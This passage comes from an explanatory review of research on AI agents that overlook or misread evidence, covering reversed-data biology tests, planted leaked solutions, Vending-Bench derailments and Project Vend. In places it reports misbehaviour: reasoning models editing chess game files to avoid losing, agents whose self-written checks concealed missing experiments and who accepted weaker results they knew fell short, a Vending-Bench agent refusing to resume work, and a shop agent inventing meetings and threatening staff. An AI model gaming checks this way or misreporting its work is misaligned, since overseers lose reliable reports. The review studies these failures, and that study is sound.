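3. When the evidence is reversed, it switches to the option the data now support.

By this measure, the Claude agents scored 41%.

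The second condition is rather harsh because the questions gave the agents no way to decline. An agent that rules out three options and picks the fourth may be reasoning sensibly, even if the gene it picks is missing from the file. When the researchers added an option saying the data were insufficient, the agents chose it in 57% of runs with the evidence removed and never with the original data. The lack of this option therefore explains part of the low score, but not the runs in which agents ignored reversed evidence, because the data in those runs did support one of the options.

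To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. Accuracy with data barely changed, from 94% to 91%, so the agents could do the analysis. They also followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

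One comparison in the study doesn't fit this explanation. If memory competes with the data, agents should follow reversed evidence less often on questions they can answer without data, but they followed it in 62% of those runs and 57% of the others. The experiment with hidden names is the better test because it changes what the agents can use from memory while keeping the questions the same. But ten questions is a small sample, and Zhang and Li had to build and check each edit by hand.

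Ordinary scores do not reveal the problem, because on unaltered data an agent that recalls PECAM1 and one that measures it both get full marks. When the data was reversed, the benchmark still used the original answers, so nearly nine times in ten a run that followed the evidence scored worse than one that ignored it. Language models that graded the agents' work also favored runs that ignored the evidence, until the researchers told them that matching the answer key was not enough.

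### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

A biologist who found PAX7 in the lining of blood vessels would suspect a labelling error rather than a discovery, and would probably be right, because a swapped column is far more likely than a mistake in well-established biology.

Some agents did reason this way. In another question, the researchers altered the data so that RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, appeared active in cone cells instead. Claude Sonnet 5 found the gene far more active in cones, rightly suspected the data, concluded that the column was probably mislabelled, and answered "rods".

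Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust such data, but reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. They also point to reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells. Agents followed these in 67% of runs, only slightly more than the 61% for all reversals. If informed scepticism were the main reason for keeping the original answer, the difference should have been much larger.

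For the silent runs, this is a good reply to the objection. An agent that distrusts a measurement should report the conflict, since the user may know that the file is correct. The agents did leave a weaker signal in their ratings of how well the data supported their answers, though someone who read only the answer would not see it. They claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the data.

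The objection still affects how to read the results. The hamstring question asked which gene researchers had used, and the answer remains PECAM1 even if the file is altered. Hiding the gene names also removed the agents' reason to suspect an error, so the rise from 58% to 93% shows that prior knowledge affected their answers, but not that they were always wrong to use it. The 41% figure measures how far correct answers depended on the data supplied, not how often the agents understood the biology.

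### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, because Monday comes three days after Friday.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and 100 people on 30 riddles and on versions altered to remove the trick. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. When a model got an altered riddle wrong, it had nearly always looked for a trick that was no longer there.

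The researchers also measured how well each model had memorised the riddles, by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest. The better a model could complete a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is more direct evidence that memory plays a role than the difference in average scores.

Questions worded like riddles nearly always contain a trick, and asking how something obvious is possible hints at one, which partly excuses the models' mistakes. But Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models still failed to check whether this particular question needed a trick. People saw the same hint and usually gave the plain answer. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all answered without extended reasoning, and the study did not test whether using it would have helped.

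### Medical questions with one detail changed

In medicine, a single detail can change the right decision. *MedEinst* (2026), a test of diagnosis, has two versions of a case with the same long list of symptoms. The patient's history includes a collapsed lung in the first version and a blood clot in a deep vein in the second, which would give a doctor more reason to suspect a clot in the lung.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on questions about the safety of medicines, with details of the patient changed. Average accuracy was 57.7% when the change meant that a warning now applied, and 37.1% when it meant that a warning no longer applied. Of the 28 models, 25 were less accurate in the second case. Models trained specifically for medicine often named a genuine risk but applied it too broadly or overlooked an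 exception, so lack of medical knowledge does not seem to be the main reason for the gap.

As with the missing legs, the models had trouble when something they expected no longer applied. The result may also reflect caution, because developers have good reason to prefer an unnecessary warning to a missing one. But that caution can also do harm if it keeps a patient from a medicine that is now safe to take.

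## Agents that see an unexpected result and carry on

The agents in the reversed-evidence experiments had one data file and one question. An agent that works for hours gets hundreds of results, most of them just what it expected, and has to pick out the few that should change what it does. An unexpected observation leads to a better decision only if four things happen:

1. The observation appears in the agent's context.
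2. The agent recognises it as odd or important.
3. The agent investigates it.
4. The agent changes its plan.

If any of the four steps fails, the observation has no effect, but the remedies differ. Teaching an agent to search more widely helps with the first step but not the second. The losses also multiply, so an agent that gets through each step 80% of the time acts on only 41% of the observations it should act on.

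### Complete solutions left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured some of these steps separately by planting the full solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it. They used three existing tests: Terminal-Bench (varied command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) and AppWorld (everyday errands in simulated apps, such as sending messages). In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, listed in the help text with the description "returns the complete solution to this task".

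Each model attempted each task ten times. The researchers counted a solution as found when it showed up in the agent's context, and as used when the agent ran any command that referred to it.

| Test | Runs in which agents found the solution | Runs in which they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

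The ranges cover three models. The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The AppWorld notice appeared in 97.54% of its runs, and the model called the command in 0.53%.

The paper concludes that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover. All three models did so on AppWorld and SWE-Bench, but on Terminal-Bench only gpt-oss-120b did, using about 46% of the solutions it found. GLM-4.7 used about 63% there.

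An agent could also count as having "used" a solution if it opened the file and then did not follow it. With the solutions in place, the success rate of gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench rose from 44.5% to 55.9%, or about 11 points. The rise would have been about 21 points if the model had opened the file equally often on tasks it could and could not solve alone, and had always followed the solution successfully. Some of the shortfall has other causes, because even agents that the researchers told to run the file succeeded only 82% of the time.

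### Seen, sometimes mentioned, rarely opened

To find out what happened in the other runs, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what each agent wrote and did in the three turns after each sighting. They checked 50 of its classifications by hand, and the evidence it had quoted was correct in all of them. Combining these classifications with the rates above shows where gpt-oss-120b lost the solution, out of every 100 runs:

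| What happened | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw it | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Saw it and never mentioned it | 22 | 78 | 76 |
| Mentioned it and made no plan to look | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Preferred its own approach, or planned to look and did not | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Used it | 37 | 17 | 0.5 |

On SWE-Bench and AppWorld, the model failed mostly because it did not recognize the solutions it saw. On Terminal-Bench, it mentioned nearly half of the solutions that it saw and left alone, so some of its failures there came from not investigating a solution it had recognized.

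The boundary between those two steps is unclear. In one AppWorld run, the agent wrote out the available apps, with "solution" listed between "simple_note" and "splitwise", then looked up phone contacts. It had mentioned the word, but it is hard to say that it recognised anything. A model's written reasoning can also leave out things that influenced the model.

In a further experiment, the researchers inserted a message when the agent discovered the file, asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant to the task. Although the message did not name the file, use of the file on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%, and success rose from 56% to 60%. Inability was therefore not the main problem. A real user could not send such a message at the right moment without already knowing that something important had appeared.

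### What raises and lowers the rate

More reasoning helped on two of the tests. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting, 28% at the middle one and 37% at the highest. Part of this rise came from finding more solutions, but the model also used a larger share of the solutions it found, up from 18% to 46%. On SWE-Bench, its use of the solution rose from under 1% to 17%. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every setting.

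Instructions also helped. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 23% of runs. Asking it to explore first raised this to 29%, and also asking it to be curious or to reflect after each command added only about one percentage point. Telling it to investigate every file it discovered raised the rate to 37%. The study used this last prompt as its standard for Terminal-Bench, so its headline figure of 37% comes from runs in which the model was explicitly told to investigate.

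Extra tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, agents had either a plain command line or a command line plus a dedicated file editor, in tests with two models and two scaffolds (the programs that run the loop around the model). Adding the editor lowered the use of discovered solutions every time. The paper's claim that removing it roughly doubles use holds for one scaffold, where use rose from 8.4% to 16.0% of runs with gpt-oss-120b. With the other scaffold, use rose from 11.3% to 17.4% for that model, and only from 19.0% to 21.5% for the second model. Agents that did open the file did so at about the same point with or without the editor, so the editor seems to make agents less likely to investigate rather than slower to do so.

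The editor also made agents better at the ordinary task, with one model's success rate on unmodified SWE-Bench problems rising from 34.1% to 40.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the most curious configurations also perform best. The claim holds for the prompts compared on Terminal-Bench, but a developer who chose tools by success rate would pick the set with the editor, which makes agents less likely to explore.

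To test the effect of narrow fine-tuning, the researchers trained one copy of Cohere's Command A Reasoning model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy succeeded more often at the first attempt (44% against 35%) but used the planted command less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Given ten attempts, the broadly trained copy solved slightly more of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the narrowly trained copy again used fewer planted solutions, this time because it found them in fewer runs (about 65% against 80%). Each copy used about 63% of the solutions it found.

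Engländer and colleagues suspect that the cause is how developers train agents. The example runs mostly show an expert whose tools return what the expert was looking for, so a model learns to fetch expected information and gets little practice in reacting to anything else. Similarly, ordinary photographs of dogs teach a model little about counting legs, because the dogs almost always have four. The explanation is plausible but untested, and three attempts to train the missing behaviour failed. One made files disappear and come back in the middle of a task, another selected examples with curious opening moves, and the third inserted misleading steps from which the agent had to recover.

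### Should an agent use a leaked answer?

An agent told to repair a program might find a file containing the solution and reasonably conclude that copying it would be cheating, and that its user wants it to do the repair itself. A low rate of use could then be a sign of good conduct, and the study would be unintentionally measuring honesty.

Engländer and colleagues mainly considered a different objection, that agents suspected a trap. They found no run in which an agent gave that reason. In any test, agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 5% of the cases where they left a solution unused. The researchers add that agents used the solutions more when they reasoned more, which they would not expect if the agents were deliberately avoiding them.

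That last argument is weak because more reasoning can also lead to more cheating. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which language models played chess from losing positions against a strong program. Reasoning models often edited the game's files instead of losing, while older models without extended reasoning tried this only after a hint that normal play would fail.

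The file names are better evidence about why agents left the solution unopened. On Terminal-Bench, agents opened it in 37.5% of runs when it was called README.md and in 37.1% when it was called solution.sh. Opening a README raises no moral concerns, so scruples probably do not explain why agents left it closed. Agents on Terminal-Bench were also told to investigate every file, so they were not following instructions when they left one unopened. On SWE-Bench, agents were no more likely to open a file whose name marked it as the solution to their specific task, to be read first, than one called SOLUTION.sh.

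The AppWorld results remain ambiguous. An agent could investigate the command only by calling it, which gave the answer away, and an agent that declined to call it without saying so would count as having ignored it. The best response would be to tell the user that a solution seemed to have leaked into the system. In most runs, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the command at all in the turns that followed, which is evidence that the model failed to recognise it, whatever it should have done next. The rates at which agents used the command are much weaker evidence of whether they would overlook an unexpected observation that they were plainly free to act on, such as a note that a database had moved.

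An agent can also waste effort acting on what it finds. When the researchers encrypted the solution and supplied a hint for decoding it, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 37.9% of runs, compared with 44.5% when there was no solution in the folder.

### A click that did not work

Agents sometimes carry on even when their own last action has clearly failed. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) saved moments when an agent's surroundings had not responded as it expected, then asked a range of models for the next action. In one case, an agent had to message two colleagues, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. After messaging Mike, it clicked to open a conversation with Mark, but the click had no effect and the screen still showed Mike's conversation. The agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

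In situations of this kind, models chose an action that contradicted what was on the screen in 21% to 56% of cases. The information was in their context, although the sign that something had gone wrong could be subtle, so the models again failed to recognize the problem. Clicks nearly always work, and the agents seem to have assumed that these had too, despite what the screen showed. Error messages did not reliably help. In cases where the system had explicitly reported an earlier mistake, the models that could read every case still acted against the evidence 19% to 40% of the time.

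The benchmark also included pop-up advertisements and surveys, which an agent should ignore. All but two models fell for them in about 2% of cases or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell for them most often, in 15% of cases, yet it was also the best at noticing that the screen had not changed. Paying closer attention to the screen may make an agent less likely to miss things but easier to distract, though one model is not enough to establish a trend.

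These rates overstate how often agents fail in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues picked moments when agents had already gone wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the grading language model's scores for the actions matched people's only about 76% of the time.

### Describing a failure and calling it normal

Recognition may involve both taking in what happened and judging that it is unusual. Mao had three small open models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, call a simple tool repeatedly. The tool failed at a set rate, which ranged across tests from one call in five to one in 10,000. At the three lowest rates, no failure occurred in 50 calls, as expected, so Mao reran those tests with one guaranteed failure after a partly artificial record of successes.

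When the models had to explain the result immediately and the system reported a failure, they called it abnormal in all nine replies. Without that report, Qwen3 8B described the faulty checksum, a number used to detect corrupted data, but still concluded in two of three replies that nothing unusual had happened. Llama 3.1 8B called the same kind of failure abnormal in two of three replies, and Mistral 7B hedged every time.

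This evidence is thin because the comparison has three replies per model, one author ran the study on a laptop, and the models are far smaller than those behind current agents. Mao also forbade the models to check the tool's output, which removed the obvious way to investigate. Still, the replies show that an agent can describe an odd result accurately in its log without treating it as odd. Searching logs for the word "unusual" would not solve this, because Qwen3 also used the word to say that no unusual events had occurred.

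### Evidence that changes nothing

In research, noticing a surprising result matters only if it affects what the researcher believes. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution or work out a hidden electrical circuit.

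A language model labelled each step of a run as, for instance, stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction or updating a belief. It then recorded which steps drew on which earlier ones. Evidence that no later step drew on counted as unused. By this method:

- 68% of the runs contained evidence that the agent gathered and did not use.
- In 71%, the agent never updated a belief.
- In 53%, it made a claim without testing it.
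- In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it.

The last figure is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it does not mean that agents held on to 74% of refuted beliefs. The first figure may also sound worse than it is, because a run seems to count if the agent leaves even one result unused. An agent with a 10% chance of overlooking each result would overlook at least one in 65% of runs with ten results.

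Agents left evidence unused in 82% of runs on procedural tasks and in 60% of runs on tasks that depend on hypotheses. A simulation that runs as planned produces many outputs that need no response, so part of the 82% is probably harmless. The 60% is more worrying, because agents can only reach the answer in those tasks by using the evidence. Of the runs on those tasks, 63% contained an untested claim.

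Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents part of an earlier successful run to continue from. In procedural tasks with a clear route, one or two good steps were enough to improve the results. When identifying molecules or ions, agents improved only if they received nearly the whole run, so a good start did not teach them to interpret later evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the labels and was also one of the three models tested, along with gpt-oss-120b and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. All three are old by October 2026 standards, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current agents.

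Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the problem extends beyond any particular model, because published papers record conclusions but leave out most of the failed attempts and abandoned ideas. A model trained on them learns a field's consensus but little about when to give it up. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation.

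Perhaps it would, but they did not test this, and human crystallographers were hostile to the finding for years. The paper takes its figures on belief revision from Ríos-García and colleagues, with whom it shares two authors, so it adds an argument but no new data on that point. It also cites a separate 2025 study by Ding and Li, in which language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis.

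### Shortfalls that agents recognised

Newer models still have this problem. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 15 unsolved research problems to nine agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Scientists had proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers. The agents had no time limit and could return to their work up to five times. According to the language model that graded the agents' 135 papers, none met all of the scientists' conditions, and 85 reported numbers that contradicted evidence the agents had recorded.

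The researchers then read the records of 64 of these projects by hand. In 58 they found what they call lenient self-verification. The term covers agents that accepted a result despite contrary evidence and agents that treated a narrow check as proof that everything was in order. The paper gives no separate counts for the two. In 34 projects, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it.

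In an example from Claude Fable 5, a check hid missing experiments from the agent that wrote it. The agent planned four groups of experiments at two settings, but its launch program covered only one setting. It then wrote a program to check for missing results, using the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never run, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. This was a failure at the first step, caused by the agent itself, because no contrary evidence reached its context. A check against the original plan would have exposed the gap.

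GPT-5.6 Sol got much further on another problem. It found that its new method beat the standard one when fitted to 80% of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it. After working hard to improve the method, it acknowledged that it had also missed its data-efficiency target and that the method did worse on all three new materials it tried. It then stopped trying to meet the objectives and wrote the paper around these results.

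Here the agent saw the evidence, recognised it and investigated, but at the last step it abandoned a goal that the task had set. Lee and colleagues object to this because the project had no deadline. Whether it was a mistake is debatable, since scientists publish negative results too. A reader of the agent's paper would learn that the method had fallen short, whereas the completion check in the other project gave no sign that anything was missing.

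## Agents thrown off course by one misread observation

An agent can also react strongly to an unexpected result and explain it wrongly. The wrong explanation stays in its context and affects how it interprets the next result and what it does in response. Those actions can produce more odd results, which seem to confirm the explanation. This is derailment, and it can start from an accurate, harmless observation.

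### How a wrong explanation sustains itself

Suppose an agent has ordered drinks that are due today. In the morning it tries to load them into a vending machine and gets an error because the storeroom has none. The delivery may be coming in the afternoon, or the ordering system may have broken down. The error would occur in either case, so it doesn't change the relative odds of the two explanations. If an afternoon delivery was 20 times as likely as a breakdown before the error, it is still 20 times as likely afterward.

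The agent nonetheless sends an email about a "system failure", and the email becomes part of its context. Suppose it later treats that phrase as fresh evidence, ten times as likely to appear if a system has failed as if the van is late. The odds in favour of the late van fall from 20:1 to 2:1. After a second email, counted the same way, a breakdown looks five times as likely as a late van, although nothing new has happened. A language model does not do this calculation, but it has learned to continue text in keeping with what came before, and a series of alarmed emails usually continues with another.

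An agent partly chooses what it observes, so acting on a wrong belief can keep it from seeing evidence against that belief. If it writes to a support desk that doesn't exist, nobody answers, and the silence looks like further proof. If it stops checking the storeroom, it never makes the one observation that would settle the question. The vehicle tracker with a gate, by contrast, kept receiving true readings until it accepted one.

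### The vending machine that stayed empty

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) observed this in a simulated business. They work at Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. It ordered goods by email and instructed a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. Suppliers confirmed each order with an expected arrival date, and the agent received another email when the goods arrived.

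The goods could arrive later in the day than the agent's first attempt to use them. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went wrong as follows:

1. It assumed that its order had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine. The second agent reported errors, because the goods were not in storage.
2. It also misunderstood the rules. It assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten consecutive days without paying the fee.
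3. At message 190 it searched the web for emergency contacts. It then wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical failure, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing.
4. The $2 fee continued. Since the agent believed that it had closed the business, it treated the fee as theft, and at message 359 it reported a cybercrime to the FBI.
5. The test program sent its standard reminder to continue the mission. The agent replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with it. It never resumed work before the run ended at message 1,076.

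By its own count, the agent had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. The fee had not changed since the first day, but the agent now interpreted it as a crime. Backlund and Petersson note that a person could have recovered by waiting for the arrival email or checking the stock later.

Other models made the same initial mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, setting deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini searched for someone who could resolve the supposed problem. It then began typing the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

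A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and later started writing a story about a despairing agent. More than 800 messages after the declaration, it noticed from the date on an email it had already seen that the goods had arrived only after it tried to stock them. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales.

### Good and bad runs of the same model

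Each model had five runs. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked each product's sales and found that more people bought drinks at weekends, while in its worst run it sold nothing.

| | Average final worth | Lowest final worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
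| One person, one run | $844 | – | 344 | – |

If one error leads to others, we would expect the number of errors to vary widely from run to run. Suppose a task has ten steps and each goes wrong 10% of the time, for an average of one error per run. If the errors are independent, only 35% of runs have none, and most of the others have just one or two. If the errors always occur together, the average is the same, but 90% of runs have no errors and 10% go wrong at every step.

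Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied 23,392 runs by ten open models on tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to over two hours. They report that success rates fell faster with task length than they would if errors were independent, and take this as a sign that agents persist in their mistakes. Mistral Nemo, for example, succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks. If a medium task were equivalent to two independent short ones, the model should have succeeded on 28.6% of medium tasks, but it succeeded on only 12.1%.

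Their success rates don't support the general claim. If a long task counts as four short ones, as in another of their examples, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than they would have if errors were independent. The direction of the effect in their argument is also wrong, because errors that occur together leave more runs free of errors, as in the ten-step example. The variation between runs of the same task is better evidence, though five runs per model give only a rough estimate of it.

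Running out of memory does not seem to explain why the vending agents failed. They could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history and had to save anything older in notes. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after this space filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before it did. Backlund and Petersson also found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the space filled up and the day sales stopped. This is weaker evidence, because with only nine models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75.

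More memory did not help either. In tests with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of memory, GPT-4o mini did worse with larger memories. An agent that repeats its conclusion in every email keeps that conclusion in memory even after the original evidence has dropped out, so forgetting may not erase a mistake.

### Newer models in a harder market

The makers of these models have since released much newer ones, so the 2025 scores are out of date. In the current version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run the business for a simulated year. Deliveries can be late, suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. On the leaderboard in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 (± $1,074). In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came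 second with $14,428, while Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5.

According to Andon Labs, the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. In the first version of the benchmark, every model's activity dropped considerably after about 120 days. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, so models still have room to improve. The averages also don't rule out rare collapses. If a model collapsed in one run out of ten, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no collapse in five runs.

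The new version penalises both too much trust and too much suspicion. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had received an order specification, and the supplier had gone out of business. Claude Fable 5.2 was too suspicious. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, cites a post by Andon Labs and reports that the model had read about the test and remembered how the simulation calculated sales. When a supplier closed, it suspected a set-up, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it finished 12th.

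Fable's explanation was largely right, because it was in a test and the closures were part of the design. But a simulated closure still leaves the machine without stock, and an explanation that fits every event equally well doesn't help an agent choose between suppliers. The report does not establish how much of Fable's low score came from this suspicion, since it also bargained poorly.

### A shop with real customers

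In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, an experiment called Project Vend. The agent could research suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the first phase was unprofitable because mistakes accumulated and customers talked the agent into discounts.

The strangest episode, which Anthropic described in June 2025, began on 31 March of that year, when the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with a woman at Andon Labs who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and it later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected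 that a language model cannot wear clothes, and the agent sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff.

The agent then noticed that it was April Fools' Day. It recorded a meeting, also invented, in which security staff told it that someone had altered it, as a joke, to believe it was human. After that it returned to normal work. Unlike Gemini 2.0 Flash, which recovered by finding the true explanation, this agent recovered by adopting a false one that still let it run the shop. The episode began with something the agent made up, for unknown reasons, rather than an observation it misread. It then developed in a similar way, with each objection leading to a more elaborate story.

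A second phase went better. It had a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional roles for other agents, but all of these changed at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. In December 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists tried a version in which one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

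### Measuring disorder in tool calls

Anecdotes like these do not show how often agents collapse, so Khanal and colleagues tried to detect collapses automatically. Their measure uses the entropy of an agent's last five tool calls:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that used tool i. It records a "meltdown" at the first step where H exceeds 1.711 bits and is also higher than it was five calls earlier. The agents had seven tools, for jobs such as reading files, running commands and searching the web.

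| Last five calls | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, used three times and twice | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, two of them used twice | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, one of them used twice | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

An agent therefore triggers the measure whenever it uses at least four different tools in five calls after a less varied stretch. An agent that listed a folder, read a file, searched the web, edited the file and read it again would trigger it, though this is a sensible way to fix a program. An agent stuck on a single tool has an entropy of zero and can never trigger it, even though the paper's description of meltdown includes looping over the same calls. A separate safeguard ended any run in which an agent made the same call with the same arguments three times in six steps.

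On the longest tasks, the measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but at most 4% of any other model's. These two models also completed the largest share of the work on those tasks. This is probably because the measure mostly detects variety, and better models use a wider range of tools on long tasks. Khanal and colleagues call the result a paradox and suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies, which sometimes degenerate into repeated calls to one tool. But the formula gives such repetition a low score, so it can't explain why these runs were flagged.

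### Five warning signs in network configuration

In their April 2026 test, Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026), in *NetAgentBench*, had agents configure and repair small computer networks, with up to 100 turns and 30 minutes for each run. They counted a meltdown if a run contained any of five signals:

- **Command loop:** the same command at least four times in a row.
- **Destructive spiral:** at least three destructive commands among five.
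- **Stagnation:** more than 25 turns with a score below 0.1 out of 1.
- **Diagnostic fixation:** ten steps in a row that only inspect the network.
- **Premature submission:** declaring the task finished with a score below 0.30.

| Model | Runs with a meltdown | Successful runs | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.7% | 24.0% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30b | 29.3% | 12.0% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 24.0% | 5.3% | 6.3 |
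| Llama-3.3 | 21.3% | 6.7% | 3.6 |

GPT-5 had the most meltdowns and the most successes. Twabi and colleagues attribute its meltdowns to longer and more ambitious attempts, and they warn against reading Llama's low meltdown rate as stability. An agent that usually stops after three or four turns does not run long enough to inspect the network ten times or stagnate for 25 turns.

Several of the signals can also occur in competent work. Routers take time to exchange information after a change, so an engineer might reasonably repeat the same connection test four times while waiting. Someone who finds a badly configured router may delete several settings before rebuilding it. An agent can also submit prematurely without losing coherence, by calmly giving up on a hard task. So although 38.7% of GPT-5's runs showed at least one signal, the share in which it actually collapsed is probably lower.

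The tasks offer some evidence that errors build on one another. In OSPF, a common routing system, an engineer must set the addresses correctly and then define areas before the routers can connect. In the records, early errors spoiled later checks and trapped agents in cycles of deletion and repair. GPT-5 succeeded in 13.3% of runs on these intermediate tasks and 16.7% on the expert ones, where the steps depended less on each other. With about 30 runs in each group, the difference is one run, but even so, the expert tasks were no harder for it.

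Neither method would reliably have caught the vending agents. Sonnet's emails differed in their wording, so they would not have formed a command loop, and a series of emails has no entropy. O3-mini made no tool calls to measure. The stagnation signal comes closest if it tracks sales instead of a score, because it then depends on what happened in the world, but it would also flag an agent that was waiting for a delivery. To tell a waiting agent from one that had gone off course, a monitor would have to check the agent's claims against the facts, for example by checking the storeroom when the agent claims that a supplier sent nothing.

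### Checking, restarting and supervising

The most direct remedy is for an agent to check the state of its environment again before acting on an explanation. Sonnet, which earned the most, often asked the second agent what it had actually done, while most other models gave instructions and never followed up. But Sonnet was also a stronger model in other ways, and it still had a failed run, so the habit was not enough. Backlund and Petersson did not test a rule that forced agents to recheck the stock after an error.

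Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad whose contents appeared in the context at every step. On long tasks, the notepad made six of the ten models worse and left the other four about as good as before. Kimi K2.5 declined the most, with its average share of completed work falling from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers blame the extra steps and text. A notepad can also preserve a wrong explanation, though they did not test whether this happened.

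Restarting with a clean context removes the wrong explanation along with everything else. Khanal and colleagues propose saving the work, starting afresh and continuing from the last verified point, but leave testing this to future work. They estimate that dividing very long tasks into short ones would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%. However, 92.9% is the model's success rate on a single short task. If a long task consisted of four such parts, the model would complete all four only 74.5% of the time (0.929⁴), which is below the original 79.8%.

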